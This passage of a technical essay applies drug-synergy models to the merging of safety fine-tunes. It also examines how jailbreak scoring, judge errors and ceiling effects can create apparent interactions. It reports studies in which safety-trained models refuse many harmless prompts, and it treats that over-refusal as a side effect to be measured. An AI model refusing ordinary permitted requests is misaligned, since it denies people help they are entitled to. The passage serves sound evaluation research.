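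1. Fit an S-shaped curve to the effect of A alone. Its main parameters are the midpoint, which is the coefficient that gives half the maximum effect, and the steepness.
2. Add a fixed amount of B and fit the curve for A again. If the two don't interact, B raises the level at which the curve starts but leaves the midpoint and steepness unchanged.
3. Repeat from the other side, adding a fixed amount of A to the curve for B.
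4. Average the two gaps between the fitted and expected effects. This is the delta score, in percentage points, for that pair of coefficients.

Computing the score across a grid shows where synergy occurs, which a single index can't. The expected effect is the Bliss prediction, calculated from fitted curves instead of raw scores. Yadav and colleagues state that the delta score is zero when a drug is combined with itself, but Wooten and colleagues list ZIP among the methods that fail this test. A small example supports Wooten and colleagues. Suppose a fine-tune follows one of ZIP's own curves, with a midpoint of 1 and a steepness of 1, so that it blocks a third of attacks at half strength and half of them at full strength. ZIP's expected effect for two half-strength copies is 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/9, or about 56%. Merging them gives the full-strength fine-tune, which blocks 50%, so the delta score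 is not zero.

MuSyC, the method of Wooten and colleagues, fits one surface to all the dose pairs and measures potency and maximum effect separately. Suppose the base model refuses 40% of harmful requests, and A can raise this to at most 85%, B to at most 80%, and the merge to at most 94%. The merge adds 9 points to the 45 that A can gain alone, so MuSyC would report a 20% increase in maximum effect. It would also report two potency factors, one for B's effect on A's potency and one for A's effect on B's. A factor of 2 for A would mean that A would reach its midpoint at half its usual coefficient when plenty of B is present.

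The distinction can change whether a combination counts as synergistic or antagonistic. In one breast-cancer cell line, Loewe's rule classed the drugs doxorubicin and MK-4827 as synergistic, while MuSyC classed them as antagonistic in both potency and maximum effect. Wooten and colleagues attribute the Loewe result to the drugs' shallow dose-response curves.

### The cost of fitting curves

Bliss needs four models, but Loewe, ZIP and MuSyC need enough points to draw a curve for each fine-tune. *Analysis of drug combinations* reports that testing a drug at fewer than three doses is unlikely to be enough to demonstrate synergy. Merging makes extra points easier to get because rescaling a task vector requires no further training, but every rescaled model still has to be evaluated. The 49-model grids that Zhu and colleagues built would provide seven coefficients per fine-tune, including zero.

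Curve fitting also magnifies noise. Vlot, Aniceto and colleagues, in *Applying Drug Synergy Metrics to Oncology Combination Screening Data*, compared repeated batches from a large screen of cancer drugs. The raw measurements of cell survival had correlations above 0.9 between batches. Bliss scores from two of the batches had a correlation of 0.93, but Loewe scores only 0.19. Vlot and colleagues could not obtain Loewe or ZIP scores for roughly 16% of the combinations in the original data. A merging study that uses Loewe should therefore repeat its evaluations and show the curves, so readers can judge how well the data determine A_E and B_E.

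### Where a coefficient stops behaving like a dose

Unlike a drug's concentration, a task vector's coefficient is not a physical quantity. A coefficient of 1 means adding the full change that training happened to produce, and longer training or a higher learning rate might have produced a larger task vector. This difference in length is harmless because doubling τ halves both coefficients, a and A_E, and leaves their ratio the same. Hanin and colleagues likewise allow doses to change units but not, in general, to undergo other transformations. However, a coefficient of 0.5 gives a point halfway along the straight line between the weights before and after training. Training may never have passed through that point, so it isn't the same as half a course of training.

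A more serious problem is that the effect may rise and then fall as the coefficient increases. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) scaled preference vectors on Llama-3.1-8B and found a smooth curve that peaked near a coefficient of 1.0. *MOMO* (2026), a model for analyzing images of Mars, performed worse on most datasets once the merge coefficient passed a threshold. In *Task Vector Descent* (2026), a model trained from scratch gained more on average when each task vector was scaled by 0.6 or 0.8 than when it was added at full strength.

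On a curve that rises and then falls, A_E can have two values. Martin-Betancor and colleagues faced this problem because high metal concentrations stop the bacteria from glowing, probably by poisoning them. Zinc produced its strongest signal at 2.43 micromolar and the same weaker signal at both 1.50 and 3.34. They distinguished such concentrations by recording whether each point lay before or after the peak. For merging, using only the rising part of each curve is simpler, since nobody wants to release a model from the falling part.

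The peak may be hard to see in attack success rates because they keep falling as the model breaks down, so capability also needs to be measured at each coefficient. This damage matters most when both fine-tunes are added at full strength, because two interchangeable fine-tunes at a coefficient of 1 each should behave like one of them at about 2. Loewe's prediction then depends on the curve near 2, where the model may already be failing.

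Loewe's rule also gives no prediction when one fine-tune can't reach the chosen effect alone. If A never refuses more than 70% and the merge refuses 90%, A_E doesn't exist. Yadav and colleagues point out that most people would see clear synergy when a combination exceeds the maximum effect of one of its ingredients, yet the Loewe prediction is undefined there. The same problem arises when a fine-tune does nothing alone, or when a helpfulness fine-tune lowers refusal. Software may still return a number in such cases. Vlot and colleagues found a Loewe score of −6,000 for a pair in which one drug had no effect at any tested dose, and judged it too low to be theoretically reasonable.

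Even when both fine-tunes reach the effect, their curves may have different shapes. Suppose A and B block these shares of attacks:

| A's coefficient | Blocked by A | B's coefficient | Blocked by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 0.7 | 64% |
| 1.25 | 92% | 1.0 | 80% |

The predicted blocking rate for the average of A and B depends on how we calculate it. Half of B blocks 50%, as much as 0.75 of A, so the average is equivalent to 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 of A and should block 92%. But half of A blocks 20%, as much as 0.2 of B, so the average is also equivalent to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 of B and should block 64%. The isobole equation gives 80%.

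Lederer, Dijkstra and Heskes (2019), in *Additive Dose Response Models*, explain that the two answers agree only if one curve is a stretched or compressed copy of the other along the dose axis, and that drugs often violate this condition. They describe a proposal to treat any result between the two substitutions as non-interacting, which here would mean anything from 64% to 92%. They prefer to average the two, which gives 78%. On two drug datasets with known classifications, this average identified interactions better than Bliss or the isobole equation.

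### Choosing between Bliss and Loewe

Nyhoegen and colleagues recommend Loewe for drugs with the same target and Bliss for drugs with different targets. *Optimal Effective Concentration Combinations and synergy evaluations for binary antimicrobial combinations* gives similar advice for antimicrobial peptides, depending on whether they attack the same bacterial structure, and also recommends using several models. Fine-tunes rarely have a known target, but we can measure some of the relevant facts. Loewe is the better main rule if A and B were trained toward the same behavior, miss mostly the same requests, and have curves with similar shapes and maximums. Bliss is better if they act at different stages and their misses overlap about as much as expected by chance. Loewe can't be used if A or B never reaches the effect alone.

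Many pairs will fall between these cases, so there is good reason to report both predictions. Outright contradictions may be uncommon. Vlot and colleagues used four rules to score 18,225 pairings of a drug combination with a cell line, and only 317 counted as synergistic by one rule and antagonistic by another. Those scores covered whole grids of doses, and conflicts were more common at single dose pairs. Tang and colleagues suggest calling a result "strong synergy" if it is above both the Bliss and Loewe predictions, and "weak synergy" if it is between them.

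Suppose A and B each block 20% of attacks at half strength and 80% at full strength, and their average blocks 60%. Bliss predicts 36% and Loewe predicts 80%, so the average counts as weak synergy. It blocks more attacks than two independent half-strength fine-tunes would, but B only partly makes up for the half of A that it replaced. A developer who only wanted to block attacks would do better to use either fine-tune alone at full strength.

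## Can the measurement alone create an apparent interaction?

Two fine-tunes that have no effect on each other can still seem to interact. Researchers can't observe a network's tendency to refuse directly. They observe a score, which depends on the attack, the prompts, the judge and the units, and any of these can produce apparent synergy or antagonism. (Percentages for fine-tunes are again invented unless a source is named.)

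### Percentages, odds and repeated attacks

Suppose fine-tunes A and B each cut the odds of a harmful response to a third, whether or not the other is present. In log-odds their effects add exactly. In percentages they don't:

| Attack | Base | A | B | Merge | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong jailbreak | 90% | 75% | 75% | 50% | −10 points |
| Weak jailbreak | 50% | 25% | 25% | 10% | +10 points |

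If we simply add the percentage-point changes, the merge looks synergistic against the strong jailbreak and antagonistic against the weak one, even though A and B each have the same effect on the log-odds in both rows. This happens because the same shift in log-odds changes a percentage a lot near 50% but only slightly near 0% or 100%.

Allowing several attempts per prompt can also create apparent synergy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of the language models that researchers use to judge responses, notes that standard evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the sampled responses. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time on the base model, 20% with A, 10% with B and 5% with both, exactly as Bliss predicts. If every prompt is equally hard and the attacker gets ten independent attempts at each, the success rates become 99.4%, 89.3%, 65.1% and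 40.1%. Bliss now predicts 58.5% for the merge, so the same merged model appears to show 18 points of synergy.

Psychologists who study memory face this problem when they want to know how much information people have lost but can measure only the probability of a correct answer. Often they know only that this probability rises with the amount of information retained. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) used four different curves to convert one hypothetical set of results, in which people seemed to forget faster in one condition than in another. Two curves preserved the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) also points out that additive effects can appear to interact when the measure is nonlinear.

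The same can be done to the earlier merge, in which the base scored 40%, A 20%, B 10% and the merge 8%. Its interaction contrast was 18 points in the unsafe direction. Now replace the percentages with other numbers in the same order:

- If 8%, 10%, 20% and 40% become 0, 1, 2 and 3, the contrast is 0 − 2 − 1 + 3 = 0.
- If they become 0, 3, 4 and 5, the contrast is 0 − 4 − 3 + 5 = −2, which is synergy.

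Nobody would choose these scales, but they show that the order of the scores doesn't determine the sign of the interaction. Loftus concluded that when researchers know only the order, they can interpret only crossovers, in which one factor's effect changes direction depending on the other. Suppose the merge had scored 12%. Adding A to the base would lower attack success from 40% to 20%, but adding A to B would raise it from 10% to 12%. On any scale that preserves the order, A would still help the base but hurt B, so changing to another such scale couldn't remove the antagonism.

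If two fine-tunes each protect on their own, a crossover requires the merge to do worse than the stronger one, so it is always antagonism. Any synergy between them can be removed by some change of scale. Synergy that holds on every scale requires a component that is useless or harmful by itself. The useless case is fragile because it depends on an effect of exactly zero. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such results "borderline nonremovable". They examined 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal and classed only four as clearly nonremovable.

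There is good reason to use percentages when deciding whether to release a model, because they reflect how many harmful responses it gives. If a merged model fulfils eight harmful requests in 100 instead of the expected five, it gives three more harmful responses, whatever scale is used to analyze the results. But the percentages alone don't justify a claim about the network, such as that two behaviors "reinforce each other" inside it.

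A result in one representation does not necessarily carry over to another. Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter (2026), in *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions*, trained a generative model on simulated signals from a wearable pulse sensor, where skin pigment and blood volume interact in a known way. For one set of unseen combinations, the model recovered essentially all of the interaction in the raw signal. After they converted the signal to the size of the pulse relative to the background, the quantity physiologists use, the model recovered only half of the interaction and introduced a spurious pattern almost twice as large as the true interaction. Similarly, in merging studies, effects that add in the logits, where Zhu and colleagues tested them, may not add in the percentage of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

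### When there is no room left to improve

Suppose the base model has an attack success rate of 40%, B has 20%, and A has 2%. Bliss predicts 1% for the merge. Even a perfect merge, at 0%, would beat this by only one percentage point, so the experiment can't reveal substantial synergy.

Cremaschi, Frigessi and colleagues (2019) give the general form of this limit in *A Bayesian approach to study synergistic interaction effects*. If p0 is the probability expected without an interaction, the interaction must lie between −p0 and 1 − p0, because the observed probability must stay between 0 and 1. Here that leaves 1 percentage point for synergy and 99 for antagonism. A survey of many strong safety fine-tunes could show plenty of antagonism and almost no synergy for this reason alone.

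A floor can also make a fine-tune look as if it has stopped working. B lowers attack success by 20 points on the base model (40% to 20%), but by only 1 point when A is present (2% to 1%). In both cases, B stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

An attack that nearly always succeeds causes the opposite error. Suppose its odds of success against the base are 10,000 to 1, and each fine-tune divides those odds by 100. The attack then succeeds 99.99% of the time on the base, 99% on A and on B, and 50% on the merge. The effects add exactly in log-odds, but the percentages suggest coalism, in which two components that are useless alone work together. Bliss predicts 98% for the merge, because the attack is so strong that A and B each barely lower its success rate.

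Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing, before they score the merge, attacks that leave the single fine-tunes well away from both ends of the scale. Testing several attack strengths is even better, since an interaction under a strong jailbreak may not occur with plain requests. Wagenmakers and colleagues add that extreme scores make statistical tests very weak, so researchers shouldn't use them to argue that an effect is absent. For example, if B and the merge both fulfil none of 100 harmful requests, researchers can't conclude that A adds nothing to B.

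### Some prompts are harder than others

Bliss fits overall scores only if the requests that get past each fine-tune overlap no more than by chance. *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing* states the same condition for cancer cells that survive each drug. Some requests are hard for any model to recognize as harmful, so the overlap can be larger than chance even if A and B don't affect each other.

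Consider one prompt, and all the attacks on it that succeed against the base. Let sA be the fraction that still succeed with A, and sB the fraction that still succeed with B. If A and B act independently on this prompt, the fraction that gets past both is sA·sB. The average over all prompts, written E[sA·sB], is then the right prediction for the merge. Applying Bliss to the overall scores gives E[sA]E[sB] instead. The two differ by the covariance, which measures whether sA and sB tend to be high on the same prompts:

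Cov(sA, sB) = E[(sA − E[sA])(sB − E[sB])]

Multiplying out the brackets leaves E[sA·sB] − E[sA]E[sB], so

E[sA·sB] = E[sA]E[sB] + Cov(sA, sB)

To see the size of the effect, suppose the base always fulfils 40 of 100 prompts and never fulfils the other 60. Of the 40, half are easy to block and half are hard:

| Prompts | sA | sB | sA·sB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy to block | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
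| 20 hard to block | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.185 |

The overall scores are again 40%, 20% and 10%, so Bliss still predicts 5%. But if A and B are independent on every prompt, the merge will fulfil 18.5% of the 40 prompts, or 7.4% of all 100. (The covariance is 0.185 − 0.125 = 0.06.) Applying Bliss to the averages would show 2.4 points of antagonism where there is none.

The range is wider if each fine-tune either always or never blocks a given prompt. Of the 40 prompts, 20 get past A and 10 get past B, so anywhere from 0 to 10 may get past both, and the merge could score anything from 0% to 10% without any interaction. The earlier result of 8% requires only that eight of the ten prompts that get past B also get past A. If A instead covers hacking and B covers weapons, there may be no prompts that get past both, and a merge that scores 0% would appear to show Bliss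 synergy.

Bliss himself allowed for overlap. Pomeroy, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Drug independence and the curability of cancer by combination chemotherapy*, give his rule for correlated susceptibility:

P = PA + (1 − PA) × PB × (1 − ρ)

Here PA is the larger of the two separate effects. When ρ = 0, the overlap is what chance would produce, and when ρ = 1, the weaker component adds nothing. In the example, the larger effect is B's 0.75 and the smaller is A's 0.5. Setting ρ to 0.6 gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80, which leaves 20% of the base's 40%, or exactly 8%. This doesn't prove that overlap is the explanation, because some value of ρ would fit any result between 5% and 10%. The overlap has to be measured from data on individual prompts.

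### What cancer trials learned from individual patients

Oncologists often call a drug combination synergistic because it works better than either drug alone. Palmer and Sorger (2017), in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability*, tested a simpler explanation called independent action, in which each patient benefits only from whichever drug works better on that patient's tumor. The combination still does better across the population because different patients respond to different drugs.

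In a trial of ipilimumab and nivolumab for melanoma, half of the patients had progressed by 3.0 months on ipilimumab alone, 7.1 months on nivolumab alone and 12.9 months on the combination. Independent action predicts 14.3 months for the combination if patients' responses to the two drugs are uncorrelated, and 12.7 months if they are weakly correlated. Independent action could explain most of the combinations Palmer and Sorger examined, but in about a third the benefit was larger than it predicts.

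In *Additivity predicts the efficacy of most approved combination therapies for advanced cancer*, Hwangbo, Patterson and colleagues (2022) then assumed that the weaker drug adds its own benefit in each patient. Only 2 of 37 approved combinations did significantly better than this sum. A merged model can likewise beat both of its parents just because A blocks some prompts and B blocks others.

Palmer and Sorger had to estimate the correlation because patients in these trials received one treatment or another. Researchers can test several drugs on copies of the same human tumor by growing it in mice. Among 41 stomach tumors, one drug held off progression for at least three months in 27% and another in 17%. Taking the better result for each tumor gives 41%. These percentages correspond to 11, 7 and 17 tumors, so only one tumor responded to both drugs.

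Prompts are at least as convenient as mice, since every model can answer the same ones. The prediction can be calculated as follows:

1. Run the same attack on every prompt many times against the base, A alone and B alone, to get three success rates per prompt: p0, pA and pB.
2. For each prompt, calculate the Bliss prediction pA × pB / p0.
3. Average these predictions over all the prompts. A prompt that none of the three models ever fulfils counts as zero.
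4. Compare the average with the merge's score on the same prompts.

Dividing by a small p0 makes the second step unstable. One solution is to use only prompts that the base fulfils nearly every time, and to select them with a separate set of runs so that lucky results don't decide which ones qualify. If the models always give the same answer to a given prompt, one run is enough, and for prompts that the base fulfils, the prediction is the number that also get past both A and B. If the answers vary at random, that count from single runs can differ from the Bliss prediction. Suppose each of 100 prompts has a success rate of 40% with the base, 20% with A and 10% with B. Bliss predicts five successes for the merge, but only about two prompts will get past both A and B in single runs.

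Even when working prompt by prompt, we still need to name the rule for combining sA and sB. Palmer and Sorger's version of independence would take the smaller of the two for each prompt instead of multiplying them. In the table of easy and hard prompts, B is the better fine-tune on both kinds, so the prediction would be 10% instead of 7.4%. The two versions agree when each fine-tune either always or never blocks any given prompt.

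### When the judge makes mistakes

Most studies use a language model to decide which responses are harmful, and the judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it also labels harmful. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that can be written as

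judged rate = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true rate

With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a merge that follows Bliss exactly would be scored like this:

| | Base | A | B | Merge | Bliss prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Judged rate | 39% | 22% | 13.5% | 9.25% | 7.6% |

The merge appears to be 1.6 points worse than Bliss predicts. False alarms hardly change the base's score but make up about half of the merge's score, and they don't cancel out when the scores are multiplied and divided.

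Real judges can be worse. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defense for models that process audio, compared its judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge flagged 43 of 314 safe responses as unsafe and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. *SARSteer* argues that the reported attack success rates are therefore upper bounds, and that the benefit of the defense is, if anything, underestimated. That reassurance doesn't extend to interactions. With the same error rates, true scores of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% would be read as 47.6%, 30.6%, 22.2% and 17.9%, against a Bliss prediction of 14.3%. The judge alone would create nearly 4 points of antagonism. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

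A test of simple addition is less vulnerable to measurement error. The false-positive rate enters the interaction contrast twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so it cancels. The measured contrast is then the true contrast multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate, which is 0.85 in the first example. This makes a real interaction look slightly smaller but doesn't create one when the true contrast is zero.

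The errors cancel only if the judge makes them at the same rates on all four models. Suppose the true rates are 40%, 30%, 25% and 15%, which add exactly. If the judge has a false-positive rate of 5% on the first three models but 10% on the merge, perhaps because the merged model writes in an unusual style, it will score the merge at 22% instead of 17.75%. The contrast is then 4.25 points when it should be zero. Gijsen and colleagues derive the same result for models that predict interactions. Errors shared by all four conditions cancel, but other errors may not.

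There is evidence that judges' error rates depend on the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 responses. One widely used judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to undisguised harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. These figures understate judges' overall accuracy, because people labeled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, and the accuracy test balanced harmful and harmless ones. The test left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. Fine-tunes of a single base should also resemble each other more than Llama resembles Gemma. Still, an error rate measured on the base may not hold for the merge. Adding more judges is not a safe solution, because for several types of request the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

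When the error rates are known, the formula can be run in reverse:

true rate = (judged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This turns 9.25% back into 5%. Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from a sample of responses that people have also labeled, and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 labeled responses to make the interval narrower than 10 points. A merging study should label samples from all four models and check each model's error rates separately. As in the *SARSteer* comparison, the labelers should not know which model wrote a response or what the judge decided.

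### Refusing everything, or making no sense

A merged model that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of 0%, so it would count as synergistic against a Bliss prediction of 5%. Partial damage is harder to notice. Suppose a merged model matches the Bliss prediction, except that it responds to 40% of all prompts, harmful or not, with meaningless text. Its attack success rate falls from 5% to 3%, which looks like synergy. The rate would also fall to 3% if the model refused those prompts instead.

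Safety training often causes this kind of over-refusal even without merging. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a reasoning model and two safety-trained versions of it on harmless prompts. The original refused 1.6%, and the safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), two safety-trained models resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts but also rejected over 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. Both studies tested single fine-tunes, so these refusals are side effects of the training rather than interactions between merged behaviors.

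However, the refusals could interact in a merge. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, attribute over-refusal to cues in the training data, some of them harmless, that a model learns to associate with refusing. Two fine-tunes may have learned different cues, and the merge might refuse a request containing a few of each that neither fine-tune would refuse. Over-refusal therefore needs its own four-model comparison. If the base refuses 2% of harmless requests, A 10% and B 12%, simple addition predicts 20% for the merge. If the merge actually refuses 45%, and its attack success rate is also lower than predicted, the most likely explanation is that it refuses requests more readily in general, not that it recognizes harm better.

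A merging study should report over-refusal beside every safety score and add a measure of coherence, such as the share of responses that are readable and on topic. Coherence is more informative on harmless prompts, such as a request for a recipe, because nonsense there is damage. Nonsense in response to a harmful request may be intended, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* mentions a defense called Circuit Breakers that trains models to produce meaningless output when asked for something harmful.

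The definition of harm can also change the result. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labelers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. By that definition, a merged model that has lost its chemistry knowledge but still tries to explain how to make a poison is unsafe. If only usable instructions count as harmful, the same model looks safer than its parents.

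With this many choices, researchers could find a measurement that makes almost any merge look synergistic. They should therefore fix the prompts, the attack and its number of attempts, the definition of harm, the judge and the scale before scoring the merge. They can use the base model and the single fine-tunes to check that the scores leave room for an interaction in either direction. They should also decide in advance how much over-refusal or incoherence would disqualify an apparent gain in safety.

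## When should adding weights produce effects that add?

Even with a perfect judge and well-chosen prompts, two fine-tunes need not have effects that add. Plain merging adds their task vectors exactly, but a model's score is a complicated function of its weights. Calculus gives a condition under which adding the weights also adds the effects. (Where no source is named, the numbers in the examples are invented.)

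### The cross term

F(θ) is the score of a model with weights θ, so Y(a,b) = F(θ0 + aτA + bτB). If F is smooth, meaning that a tiny change in the weights changes the score and its slopes only slightly, then its gradient and Hessian describe it near the base model. The gradient, g, lists the slope of the score with respect to each weight. The Hessian, H, is a square matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j increases.

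A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its slopes and curvatures at one point, gives

Y(a,b) = F(θ0) + a·gᵀτA + b·gᵀτB + ½a²·τAᵀHτA + ½b²·τBᵀHτB + ab·τAᵀHτB + higher-order terms

Here gᵀτA is the slope of the score along A's task vector. Setting b to 0 leaves the terms for A alone, and setting a to 0 leaves the terms for B alone. When we put the four scores into the interaction contrast, every term that involves only one fine-tune cancels:

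Y(a,b) − Y(a,0) − Y(0,b) + Y(0,0) = ab·τAᵀHτB + higher-order terms

The cross term τAᵀHτB measures how A changes the effect of B. On the base model, the score's slope along τB is gᵀτB. After A is added at coefficient a, that slope is about gᵀτB + a·τAᵀHτB. So the effects add when moving along one task vector leaves the slope along the other unchanged. They can add even if A's effect curves as its own coefficient rises, because A alone has the same curve and the contrast subtracts it.

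The interaction is proportional to ab, so it is sensitive to the size of the update. If a full-strength sum has a contrast of 8 points, the average of the same two fine-tunes should have a contrast of about 2. Doubling the length of both task vectors, perhaps by training for longer, would quadruple the contrast while doubling the first-order effects.

If B is a copy of A, the cross term becomes τAᵀHτA, which is A's own curvature. Simple addition therefore passes the self-merge test only when A's effect is linear.

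The formula also shows how a change of scale creates an interaction. Suppose a function φ converts the score, for instance from log-odds to a percentage, and let φ′ and φ″ be its slope and curvature at the base model's score. The cross term on the new scale is

φ′·τAᵀHτB + φ″·(gᵀτA)(gᵀτB)

Even if τAᵀHτB is zero, the two fine-tunes interact on the new scale whenever φ is curved and each has some effect alone. The term that the change of scale adds is proportional to the product of their slopes, so it vanishes if either slope is zero. Near the base model, a change of scale therefore can't remove potentiation, in which one fine-tune has no effect alone but strengthens the effect of the other.

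### Perpendicular task vectors can still interact

Merging papers often report the cosine similarity of two task vectors, which is zero when the vectors are perpendicular (τAᵀτB = 0). Additive effects instead require τAᵀHτB = 0. Neither condition implies the other unless H has a special form, as it does when curvature is the same in every direction.

Two fine-tunes can change entirely different weights and still have effects that don't add. For example, a network might have two layers with one weight each and output the product of the weights. Both weights start at 1. Fine-tune A raises the first to 2, and fine-tune B raises the second to 2, so their task vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. Each fine-tune alone raises the output from 1 to 2. Adding the two increases to the base output gives 3, but the merged network outputs 2 × 2 = 4. Similarly, a safety-trained model might have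 an early layer that detects harm and a later layer that turns detection into refusal. Improving both could help more than the sum of the separate improvements.

Low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that effects will add. Choudhary and colleagues report that a merge of two safety fine-tunes collapsed even though the two were nearly perpendicular.

Researchers can measure curvature directly. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, but software can multiply H by a vector without writing out the matrix. *MergeMix* (2026), which uses merging to choose mixtures of training data, measured curvature this way for four data domains. It found that moving the weights along one domain's gradient changed that domain's gradient more than it changed another domain's. The task vectors were also nearly perpendicular. These measurements suggest weak interactions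 in the training loss, but they don't give the sign of any cross term, and refusal may have a different Hessian from the training loss.

One can also estimate the cross term without calculating derivatives by merging A and B at small coefficients, such as a = b = 0.1, and dividing the interaction contrast by ab, here 0.01. The division magnifies measurement noise a hundredfold, so this works only with a precise score, such as the average log-odds of a refusal.

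### Where the expansion fails

A judge's yes-or-no verdict can change abruptly as the weights change. Suppose a model refuses when some internal signal exceeds 1. The signal is 0 in the base model, and fine-tunes A and B each raise it by 0.6. Their effects on the signal add exactly, to 1.2, so the merged model refuses even though neither fine-tuned model does. All the verdict's derivatives are zero at the base model, so the expansion predicts no interaction.

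Averaging over many prompts spreads out these jumps without removing them. Sampling the model's responses at random helps more, because the probability of a harmful response is then a smooth function of the logits, even with a yes-or-no judge. If the model always picks the most likely token, a small change in the weights can abruptly change the whole response.

The expansion may also be a poor guide for large updates if the curvature changes between the base and the merged model. The exact contrast is ab times the average of τAᵀHτB over all the merges between the base and (a,b), with H recalculated at each one, whereas the expansion uses only the value at the base. One check is to compare the contrast at full and half strength. Halving both coefficients divides the second-order term by 4 and cubic terms by 8, so a ratio far from 4 means that higher-order terms matter.

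Some fine-tuning moves the weights far enough for curvature to matter. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-classification tasks and added the task vectors, scaled by the best common coefficient. The merged model averaged 71.4% accuracy. When they put the same task vectors into a first-order approximation of the network, which keeps the slopes and drops the curvature, average accuracy was 57.1%.

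*Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) includes second-order terms, but must assume a limit on how fast the Hessian changes to control the cubic remainder. Both this paper and *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) expand the loss around each fine-tuned model instead of the base model. Their bounds limit how much worse the merged model is than a fine-tuned parent, and this gap combines dilution, side effects and interaction.

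### Cross-task linearity

Despite this curvature, merged networks can behave in a surprisingly linear way. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activations of an averaged model with the average of its parents' activations. For models fine-tuned from the same base, the two were often nearly equal at each layer they examined:

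f(αθA + (1 − α)θB) ≈ αf(θA) + (1 − α)f(θB)

Here f gives the activations at one layer and α is a number between 0 and 1. More pretraining strengthened this cross-task linearity, while the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks had little effect on it.

If the relation holds exactly between A and B and between the base and each of them, the average's activations have an interaction contrast of zero. The relation between A and B isn't enough by itself, because it doesn't cover A at half strength without B.

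Zhou and colleagues also prove a bound on the departure from linearity for a smooth output:

α(1 − α)/2 × largest curvature × ‖θA − θB‖² + higher-order terms

The squared distance in this bound is zero for identical fine-tunes and ‖τA‖² + ‖τB‖² for perpendicular ones. Perpendicular task vectors therefore don't make the bound tight, but short task vectors and a flat landscape do.

The evidence is limited when applied to safety. The experiments used image classifiers and the text model T5, and the team left a thorough study of large language models for later. Nearly equal activations could also lead to different responses to a prompt near the boundary between refusal and compliance.

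### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a different explanation for why task vectors can be combined. In their account, each task has its own set of inputs, and the sets don't overlap. A network is "weight disentangled" for A and B if the merge behaves as follows:

- On A's inputs, it gives the same output as A alone at coefficient a.
- On B's inputs, it gives the same output as B alone at coefficient b.
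- On all other inputs, it gives the same output as the base.

The disentanglement error, ξ(a,b), is the share of A's inputs on which the merge and A alone give different predictions, plus the corresponding share for B's inputs, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Each single model uses the same coefficient as in the merge, so dilution doesn't raise the error. However, the error doesn't distinguish B's side effect on A's inputs from an interaction between A and B, and it counts improvements and failures alike. In CLIP, the error was small near the base model and rose when both coefficients exceeded 1.

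Disentanglement is a stronger condition than additivity. Under disentanglement, B changes nothing on A's inputs, whether or not A is present, so the interaction contrast there is zero. Additivity requires only that B's effect on those inputs be the same with and without A.

The first-order approximation illustrates the difference. It computes

f(x; θ0) + J(x)τ

where x is the input and J(x) contains the slopes of the network's outputs. Adding task vectors in this model always adds their effects on the outputs, though not necessarily on a percentage score. But B leaves A's inputs alone only if J(x)τB = 0 for each of them, a condition that Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, derive. They would need B to be perpendicular to the slopes on A's inputs, not just to τA.

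Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that training the first-order approximation itself, known as linearized fine-tuning, produced better merges. The sum of eight such task vectors reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Merging also worked better with pretrained networks. When they fine-tuned randomly initialized networks, the individual models averaged 48.5% on their tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

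### Enforcing disentanglement during training

Three methods from 2026 try to produce fine-tunes that merge well. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, add a penalty while training B:

b²·τBᵀGτB

G averages JᵀJ over A's data, so the penalty is the average squared change that B makes to the linearized model's outputs on A's inputs. A's developers can share an approximation of G without sharing the data. The penalty, which doesn't contain τA, limits B's side effects. The outputs add because the model is linearized.

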